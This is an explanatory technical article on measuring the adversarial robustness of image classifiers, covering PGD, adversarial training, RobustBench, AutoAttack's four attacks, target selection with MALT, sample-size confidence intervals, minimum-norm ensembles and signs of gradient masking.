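# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers on large datasets at different training budgets

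## What robust accuracy is and which datasets it is measured on

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Researchers usually rank them by clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model labels images that someone has altered to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network mislabeled every image they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

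Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them barely readable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing robustness therefore requires an attacker who searches for the worst change, and the tester has to specify in advance what that attacker may do.

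### The attacker's limits and the score

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with correct label $y$. The classifier $f$ gives every class a score, and its label is the class with the highest one. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image. The perturbation bound ε caps the size of $\delta$, and there are two common ways to measure that size:

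- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. It lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Most work also assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, weights included, and can therefore compute how each pixel affects the output. Robust accuracy is then the share of test images that keep their correct label under every permitted change:

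$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\substack{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\\ x_i+\delta\in[0,1]^d}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is taken over all permitted changes, so an image counts as misclassified if any one of them makes the model mislabel it. Dividing the sum over the $n$ test images by $n$ gives the share of images that the model labels correctly under every permitted change. Since $\delta=0$ is always permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

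Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice the tester runs an attack and counts an image as robust if the attack fails. A better attack might have succeeded, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one. (Certification methods prove lower bounds instead, which often fall well short of the truth.)

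In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show how loose the upper bound can be. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network in several ways, with ε fixed at 8/255. The network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. When they computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, it classified 64.2% correctly. Because the result for a single network varies this much, a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

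### PGD and adversarial training

The multi-step attack in those figures is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model with weights $\theta$ becomes more wrong about the label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted region around $x$. For an ℓ∞ bound, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original, and testers also clip to the valid pixel range. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the region. The one-step version with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and no random start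 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

To check whether a local search like this can be trusted, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. That was too optimistic as a guide to testing. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, lowered almost all the robust accuracies that defence papers had originally published.

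Training can use the same attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the permitted change to an image that increases the loss most. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average low. Training uses the loss instead of the number of misclassified images because that number has no useful gradient.

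Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the training loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Their CIFAR-10 recipe used seven attack steps of size 2/255 within a bound of 8/255. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which is the main reason adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training. Many later methods, such as TRADES, keep this loop but change the loss.

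### One image, three classes

In a toy example, an image has four pixel values, $x=(0.6,\,0.5,\,0.6,\,0.6)$, and its correct label is "cat". The model is linear, so it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

| Class | Weights | Score, original image | Score after the attack (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −1, 3, 0) | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| dog | (−1, 1, 1, 3) | 2.30 | 2.43 |
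| truck | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.16 |

The score for "cat" is 0.20 higher than the score for "dog". The weight differences between the two classes are (3, −2, 2, −3), so the attacker lowers the first and third pixel values and raises the second and fourth. If every value moves by ε, the lead shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute differences, or 10ε. At ε = 8/255 that is about 0.31, which is more than the 0.20 lead, so the label flips to "dog".

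Starting from the original image, PGD with steps of 2/255 finds the same change. The lead falls to 0.12 after one step and 0.04 after two, and is negative after the third. The fourth step reaches the edge of the permitted region, and after that the projection undoes any further movement.

At ε = 8/255, the attacker cannot change the prediction to "truck", because "truck" trails by 1.40 and the attacker can close at most 8ε, about 0.25. At ε = 4/255, the attacker cannot change the prediction to "dog" either, because the most the attacker can close is 10ε, about 0.16, which is less than the lead over "dog". The same model therefore counts as robust on this image at 4/255 but not at 8/255.

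### Two meanings of "budget"

Papers in this field use "budget" for two unrelated quantities. One is the perturbation bound ε, which limits how much the attacker can change an image at test time. The other is the training budget, which is the compute, data and tuning effort the defender uses to produce the model. Croce and colleagues, for instance, call the values of ε on their leaderboard "fixed budgets" and elsewhere in the same paper write of a "computational budget".

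The attacker's limit and the training budget are easy to confuse because both affect the score. The documentation of the *RobustBench* software package, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, both tested with AutoAttack at a bound of 8/255. One scores 54.92% and the other 67.31%. Because the attacker's limit was the same, the 12-point gap comes from how their makers trained them, including what data they used. The scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from a better method and how much from a larger training budget.

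### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack and provides a collection of downloadable models. Croce and colleagues set it up in 2020 because published defences kept failing under stronger attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ℓ∞ leaderboards held 98 robust models for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

A model must meet three conditions to enter:

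- Its output must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. A model that rounds its input coarsely, for example, leaves gradient attacks with nothing to follow.
- It must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and it also blurs the definition of the score, since the same image can get different labels on different runs.
- It must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very hard or very expensive.

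Standard attacks often fail on models that break these conditions, even though the models aren't much harder to fool. The rules therefore restrict the benchmark to models whose robustness it can measure reliably, and Croce and colleagues accept that this restriction may bias research away from the excluded designs. A new entry also needs a public paper, and its submitters must share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public.

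### The datasets

Four datasets account for most of the results. The two smallest are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 500 training images per class (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*). Its organisers released the test set without labels (Olympus software documentation, *Tiny ImageNet*), so researchers score models on the labelled validation images. ImageNet-1k is the largest, and researchers also test on its validation set.

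| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training images | Images for testing | Customary ℓ∞ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 10,000 (validation) | no RobustBench standard |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | varies, often cropped to 224×224 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 (validation); RobustBench uses 5,000 | 4/255 |

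RobustBench also has an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.5. If an attacker spreads that perturbation evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each value changes by about 2.3/255, so ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores measure different things even on the same dataset.

Scores from different rows of the table are not directly comparable. XCiT-L12, a vision transformer with adversarially trained versions on three of the RobustBench boards, scores 57.58% on CIFAR-10, 35.08% on CIFAR-100 and 47.60% on ImageNet. The ImageNet attacker has half the perturbation bound, and the ImageNet training set is about 25 times larger, so the higher score does not mean that ImageNet is easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

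The minimum robust accuracy a model can easily reach also differs between datasets. A model that always predicts the same class is unaffected by attacks, and it would score 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on a dataset with a thousand balanced classes. The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness varies too. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure relies on approximate matches; with exact matches only, it is 14.0.

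Even comparisons between ImageNet scores need some care. Croce and colleagues test on a fixed random sample of 5,000 images because running computationally demanding attacks on all 50,000 is infeasible. The top two models in the package tables, at 59.68% and 59.56%, therefore differ by six images. Input resolution and cropping can also vary between models, which changes the space the attacker searches. In RobustBench, both count as design choices, like architecture, and the perturbation limit is 4/255 for every model.

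### What many classes and high resolution change

In the toy model, the cat image was robust only if the attacker could not get it classified as "dog" or "truck". CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image and ImageNet has 999, and the attack succeeds if it produces any one of them.

The classes added in CIFAR-100 also tend to look alike. Krizhevsky kept the CIFAR-10 classes distinct, even leaving pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck". CIFAR-100 has separate classes for pickup trucks, for five kinds of tree, and for leopards, lions and tigers within its group of large carnivores. When a model separates maples from oaks by only a thin margin, a smaller perturbation can change the label.

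Resolution matters because small changes to many pixels add up. The attacker's total effect in the toy model was ε times a sum over pixel values, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of these values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such linear behaviour is the main cause of neural networks' vulnerability. A network with 49 times the inputs is not necessarily 49 times as vulnerable, since its weights on each input may be smaller.

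The effect on compute is more certain. One pass through the ImageNet training set at that resolution processes roughly 1,250 times as many pixel values as one pass through CIFAR-10, before multiplying by the number of attack steps. This is why so many robustness studies use only CIFAR-10, which leaves it unclear how far their findings apply to ImageNet.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, doubt that robustness results on small images carry over to larger ones. They attacked ordinary networks and passed the altered images through a simple detector that examines each image's frequency spectrum. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32, 11% of AutoAttack's images both fooled the network and escaped the detector, compared with about 4% at 64×64. This is decent evidence that these attacks become easier to detect as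 images grow, but weak evidence about defences, because none of the networks had adversarial training and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

The XCiT family allows a more direct but narrow check of whether rankings on CIFAR-10 carry over to the other datasets. The package tables list small, medium and large versions on all three datasets, and their order by robust accuracy is the same on each. The gain from small to large differs, at 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on ImageNet.

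## Running the attack: AutoAttack and its settings

The XCiT scores, like all the ℓ∞ scores on RobustBench, come from AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to replace the PGD tests that researchers ran on their own defences with settings they chose themselves. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models tested from then-recent papers. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

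The tester chooses the norm and ε and tunes nothing else. AutoAttack then runs four attacks in a fixed order. The last column below shows the number of forward and backward passes per image, as calculated in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

| Attack | Information it needs | Runs | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | gradients | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
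| Targeted APGD, DLR loss | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square | class scores only | 1 run of 5,000 steps | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 9,727 |

### APGD and its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few iterations, so an attack with a thousand PGD steps is not necessarily strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

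The first step size η is 2ε, which is the full width of the range that a pixel value may move in. Each update combines a normal PGD step with some of the previous movement:

$$z^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^t)+0.25\,(x^t-x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection back to the permitted region, as before. The second term is momentum, which keeps the search from jumping around too much while the steps are large.

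In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η at a check if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. At the first check, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- The last check left η unchanged, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving η, the search restarts from the best point it has found. The long interval before the first check lets it explore the whole permitted region, and later checks are closer together because small steps produce small, frequent gains.

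Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the most reliable PGD version. Changing the loss made a bigger difference than switching from PGD to APGD.

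### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers. If $z_i$ is the score, or logit, that the model gives to class $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability computed from those scores, then the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so both terms are close to zero. Single-precision arithmetic may round them to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

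A model can get into this state without becoming more robust. In the cat, dog and truck example, the scores were 2.50, 2.30 and 1.10. Multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its prediction for any image, but it raises the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 0.2 to 200. The probability of "dog" is then about $e^{-200}$, which is too small for single precision to represent, and the gradient becomes zero. Croce and Hein saw this happen with a real CIFAR-10 defence. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD on cross-entropy but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

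The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is negative when the predicted label is correct. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels in the fraction. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the loss uses only differences between scores. These two operations also leave the predicted label unchanged.

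For the toy image, DLR is −0.20/1.40, or −0.14, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. After the attack at 8/255, it is about +0.09. A positive value means the model gives the wrong label.

AutoAttack uses a version that steers the image towards a chosen target class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. The original denominator would then be the numerator with its sign reversed, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. Averaging the third and fourth scores prevents this, but it means that the targeted loss needs at least four classes.

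With APGD as the optimiser, average robust accuracy over the 43 models was 48.53% under the untargeted DLR loss and 54.00% under cross-entropy. Several of these models use defences whose gradients were nearly useless under cross-entropy, so the gap is usually smaller for an ordinary adversarially trained model.

### FAB and Square

The remaining two attacks work differently from APGD, so they can succeed where it fails. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the image counts as broken if that change is no larger than ε. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. The original untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every step, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Computing a thousand takes too much time and memory. Targeted FAB considers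 only the boundary between the correct class and one target, so the time and memory it needs don't grow with the number of classes.

Square uses no gradients. It changes a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if the new class scores are closer to a misclassification. This makes it a weak attack on most models with useful gradients. On one discontinuous CIFAR-10 model, however, Square reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%.

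### Why all four attacks must fail

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly before the attacks and all four attacks fail, because a single successful attack shows that the image is not robust. Adding an attack can lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. Since every measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, a lower value is a better estimate.

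Croce and Hein's results for a robust ImageNet model, at ε = 4/255 on 1,000 images, show how this works:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 27.7% |
| Targeted FAB | 28.4% |
| Square | 46.8% |
| All four combined | 27.6% |

Averaging the four scores would give 33.5%, which doesn't correspond to any attacker. The combination breaks only one more image than targeted APGD alone. On other models, the attacks break different images, so combining them matters more. One CIFAR-10 model kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted APGD and 31.19% under FAB, but 29.35% under all four. *Mind the box* (2021) describes a version of AutoAttack for the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. In that version, the combination broke more images than the best single attack on every model.

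AutoAttack saves time by running each attack only on images that survived the previous ones, since further attacks on a broken image cannot change the result. The attack that needs the least computation runs first and removes most of the breakable images with 200 passes each. Square, which accounts for about half of the total computation, runs only on images that survived all the other attacks.

A robust model therefore takes longer to test than a weak one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the average number of passes per image for ten ImageNet models at 4/255. It ranged from 2,794 for a model with 27.7% robust accuracy to 5,347 for one with 53.9%. The number is roughly 9,727 times the robust accuracy, plus about a hundred. Testing the stronger model on 5,000 images takes about 27 million passes.

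Croce and colleagues needed 1.6 hours to run AutoAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 25.31% robust accuracy, using 5,000 images and one V100 graphics card. A CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 with 62.82% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours on 10,000 images, because the network was larger and most of its images were still classified correctly at the end of the attack.

### Nine targets out of 999

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The limit saves compute, since running targeted APGD against all 999 classes would take about 200,000 passes per image. The first APGD run and Square don't aim for a particular class, so they can still cause a misclassification into one of the other 990 ImageNet classes, but no attack targets those classes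 directly.

APGD is stronger on ImageNet when it targets specific classes. The ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested had 32.0% robust accuracy against untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and five random restarts, but 27.7% against nine targeted runs. The targeted version also lowered accuracy further on both of the CIFAR-100 models they tested, by 3.2 and 1.3 points.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why an untargeted search can miss adversarial examples. The usual margin loss compares the correct class with whichever wrong class currently scores highest. From a bad starting point, the search can get stuck on a wrong class that can never outscore the correct one within the permitted region. Their MultiTargeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class. They prove that, for a linear model, this always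 finds the best attack if every wrong class gets a run.

They also simulated a million small linear classifiers with three classes. MultiTargeted found an attack whenever one was possible. Ordinary PGD, also with two runs, found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Untargeted PGD does worse when fewer classes are reachable, which is a little worrying because a good robust model has few reachable classes. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where Gowal and colleagues could construct examples that favour either method.

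Nine targets may not be enough, because the nine highest-scoring classes are not necessarily the easiest to reach. In the toy model, "dog" trailed by 0.20 and the attacker could close a gap of 10ε, so an ε of 0.02 was enough. "Truck" trailed by 1.40, but if its weights had let the attacker close a gap of 100ε, an ε of 0.014 would have been enough. "Truck" would then have been the easier target despite its much lower score.

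Melamed and colleagues turn this into a method of choosing targets, called MALT. For each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, they divide the score gap by the size of the gradient of that gap:

$$\text{difficulty of class } j=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|}$$

They then run targeted APGD on the nine classes with the lowest difficulty. The formula gives the exact distance to each class for linear models under the ℓ2 norm. For neural networks it is an approximation, which they support with a proof for two-layer networks and measurements on larger ones.

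In tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more. It broke one of the extra ImageNet images by targeting the class ranked 18th by score, and another by targeting the class ranked 52nd. MALT uses 1,900 passes on an image it fails to break, about a fifth as many as AutoAttack.

This is good evidence that AutoAttack's ImageNet scores are slightly too high because of the classes it picks. It doesn't show that a longer list would help, since MALT also attacks nine classes. No result here gives the ImageNet score at 4/255 with, say, 50 or 100 targets chosen in the usual way. Taking more classes at random looks unpromising. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sampled 100 wrong classes to estimate the easiest ImageNet target, but a sample of that size has only about a one in ten chance of including it.

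Three of the top entries on the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard were tested with MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack, which lowered their scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points.

### Settings to fix and report

AutoAttack fixes the attack, but the tester still decides what to apply it to. The RobustBench bound of 4/255 for ImageNet applies to the network's input, after resizing and cropping. An ℓ∞ bound limits each pixel value separately, so it has the same meaning at any resolution, while the meaning of an ℓ2 bound depends on the resolution. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 3.0 moves each value by about 2.0/255, but over a 384×384 image it moves each value by only about 1.2/255. Stating the resolution is therefore even more important when reporting ℓ2 robustness than when reporting ℓ∞ robustness.

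The attack has to work on ordinary pixel values, with normalisation as the first layer of the model. Most ImageNet networks expect inputs with the mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. A tester can easily make the mistake of normalising first and then applying a bound of 4/255. The attack can then change the real pixel values by only about 0.9/255, so the model looks far more robust than it is. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 also makes sense only for ordinary pixel values.

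Croce and colleagues noticed that different versions of PyTorch and torchvision changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspect small differences in how the libraries resize images, so they fixed the versions at torch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2. They saw no such effect on the other datasets and don't expect it to change rankings. A tester using newer software can check the setup by first scoring a published model and comparing the result with its leaderboard entry.

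AutoAttack's own randomness matters even less. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on four models, and the standard deviation of the score never exceeded 0.018 points. This doesn't include the variation from retraining a model with another seed, which is a larger concern when comparing methods.

### How many test images

Croce and colleagues published the identifiers of the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, so anyone can test on the same ones. Many papers use fewer. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, as did Scionis and colleagues.

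A score on a sample differs from the score on all possible test images by chance. If $\hat p$ is the measured robust accuracy and $n$ is the number of images, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At 55% robust accuracy, the square root of $0.55\times0.45$ is 0.497, which gives:

| Test images | 95% interval at 55% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 51.9% to 58.1% |
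| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 53.6% to 56.4% |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 54.6% to 55.4% |

Halving the confidence interval takes four times as many images and about four times as much compute. With 1,000 images, an improvement of one or two points over another paper's score may be due only to a different sample of images. If two papers each use their own random sample of 5,000 images, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about ±2 points.

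Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because a paired test can account for how hard each image is. This is a good reason to use the published RobustBench identifiers instead of a new sample. The confidence interval does not measure the quality of the attack, and a stronger attack would lower the score on 50,000 images just as it would on 1,000.

### Cheaper tests during development

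Someone comparing dozens of training settings can't run all of AutoAttack on each one. The options below need much less compute. The pass counts are for an image that survives the attack, and the third column gives how far each result was above the AutoAttack score.

| Test | Passes | Above AutoAttack | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps, margin loss | 80 | about 1 point | CIFAR-10 |
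| Targeted APGD, 3 targets, 20 steps | 120 | under 0.5 on average | CIFAR-10 |
| APGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 200 | 3.4 points | one ImageNet model |
| Targeted APGD, 9 targets, 100 steps | 1,800 | 0.1 points | one ImageNet model |
| MALT, 9 targets, 100 steps | 1,900 | none, or slightly below | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |

The first row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who tested models trained with very different amounts of compute. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, which is the DLR loss without its denominator. The second row comes from Croce and colleagues, who used the short test to measure accuracy class by class. Both figures are for CIFAR-10, where three targets cover a third of the wrong classes. On ImageNet the same test would cover only 3 of the 999 wrong classes, so the gap could well be larger. A tester can check this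 by running both tests on a few ImageNet models.

Settings matter in a short PGD test. Gowal and colleagues found that the most common ones, sign-gradient steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss, were never the best choice on any dataset they tried, including ImageNet. They usually start with the margin loss and the Adam optimiser, using a step size of 0.1 that is divided by 10 halfway through and again at three quarters, and then adjust these values for each model.

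The gap between robust accuracy measured by a weaker attack and by AutoAttack varies with the training method, so a weaker attack can change the ranking of models. Under APGD with cross-entropy, two of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 57.07% and 57.00%, but under AutoAttack they had 43.48% and 53.42%. The first was trained with an unusual loss that gave cross-entropy attacks poor gradients. A weaker attack is therefore fairly safe for choosing a learning rate or checkpoint within one method, but much less safe for comparing methods with different losses. For a final result there is little reason to use anything weaker than the full AutoAttack, because RobustBench scores come from it and Bunzel describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

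### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack gives the accuracy at one ε. To learn what happens at 2/255 or 6/255, the tester has to run it again. Scionis and colleagues instead combine minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that alters the label. If $d_i$ is the size of the smallest successful change that any of the attacks finds for image $i$, then one evaluation gives the robust accuracy at every ε:

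$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\,[\,d_i>\varepsilon\,]$$

An image that the model already mislabels has $d_i=0$. As with AutoAttack, the resulting curve is an upper bound.

To build the ensembles, they collected seven such attacks, several of which work only for certain norms. One is a new version of APGD that adjusts ε for each image during the run, tightening the bound after a success and loosening it after a failure. They ran each attack for up to 500 steps on 17 robust models, 5 of them for ImageNet, and recorded the smallest successful change after every 10 passes. They added random restarts and runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

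A greedy algorithm then divided a fixed number of passes among the attacks, at each stage extending whichever attack gave the largest improvement per additional pass. It measured improvement by how much an ensemble reduced the area under the accuracy curve, as a share of the reduction achieved by the whole collection. This produced three nested ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue the same run if the answer is unclear.

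For ℓ∞, the largest ensemble uses 12,000 passes, most of them on random restarts and only 100 on targeted runs. AutoAttack's design is quite different, which may be why the ensemble does slightly worse at the standard ImageNet bound of 4/255. At that bound, AutoAttack gave the lower score on eight of the ten ImageNet models, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The two methods tied on one model, and the ensemble gave the lower score on the other, by 0.5 points. Both attacked the same 1,000 images, so the choice of images doesn't explain the differences.

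Over the whole curve, the ensemble did better than AutoAttack on eight of the ten. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because Scionis and colleagues measured both methods against the best results of the collection that the ensemble was built from, and they reconstructed AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its scores at ten values of ε.

On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 bound of 3.0, the largest ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack for all ten models, and for one of them it reduced the figure from 20.3% to 15.5%. All ten had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so using AutoAttack to test whether an ℓ∞ model also resists ℓ2 changes may overstate its robustness by several percentage points.

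At a single ε, the 12,000-pass ensemble takes two to four times as much compute as AutoAttack on these ImageNet models, but it takes less when the tester wants accuracy at several bounds. Testers have some reason to measure several, since all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking as ε varied. But only one pair swapped places at a bound above 4/255, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller bounds, where clean accuracy has more influence on the score.

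The ensembles use only gradient-based attacks and have no counterpart to Square, which is gradient-free. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles cannot properly test a model whose gradients mislead the attacker. AutoAttack is the safer test for such a model, though it may also need to be supplemented with an attack designed for the model's defence.

Their most practical suggestion is a way to reject weak models early. If a new model's 4,000-pass curve lies below an existing model's 12,000-pass curve, the tester can stop, because more passes can only lower the new curve. This settles which model does better under these ensembles, but a stronger attack could still lower the existing model's curve.

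## Checking that a score is not inflated and what it leaves out

AutoAttack counts only the adversarial images it finds. On some models it misses most of them, because the gradients it follows are zero or noisy, or point in a useless direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial images still exist within the perturbation bound, and an attacker with a better method could find them. Multiplying the toy model's scores by 1,000 masked its gradients.

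Masking is often accidental. Rounding, random noise and very confident outputs can all cause it, and a designer may have introduced them for other reasons. A tester should therefore check for masking even when nobody meant to block the attack.

### Signs of gradient masking

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. If Square, which uses only class scores, breaks many images that survived APGD and FAB, then those two attacks are failing because the model's gradients are unreliable. This happened on the discontinuous CIFAR-10 model in the previous section. A tester can also compute adversarial images on a different model and try them on the defended one. These should fool the defended model less often than a direct attack does, as in Mądry and colleagues' test. If the weaker attack breaks only one or two images out of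 5,000 that the stronger one missed, that is little evidence of a problem, since any two attacks break slightly different images.

The score should also level off as the tester adds attack steps and restarts. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the score by several points, the reported figure mostly reflects how many steps the tester ran.

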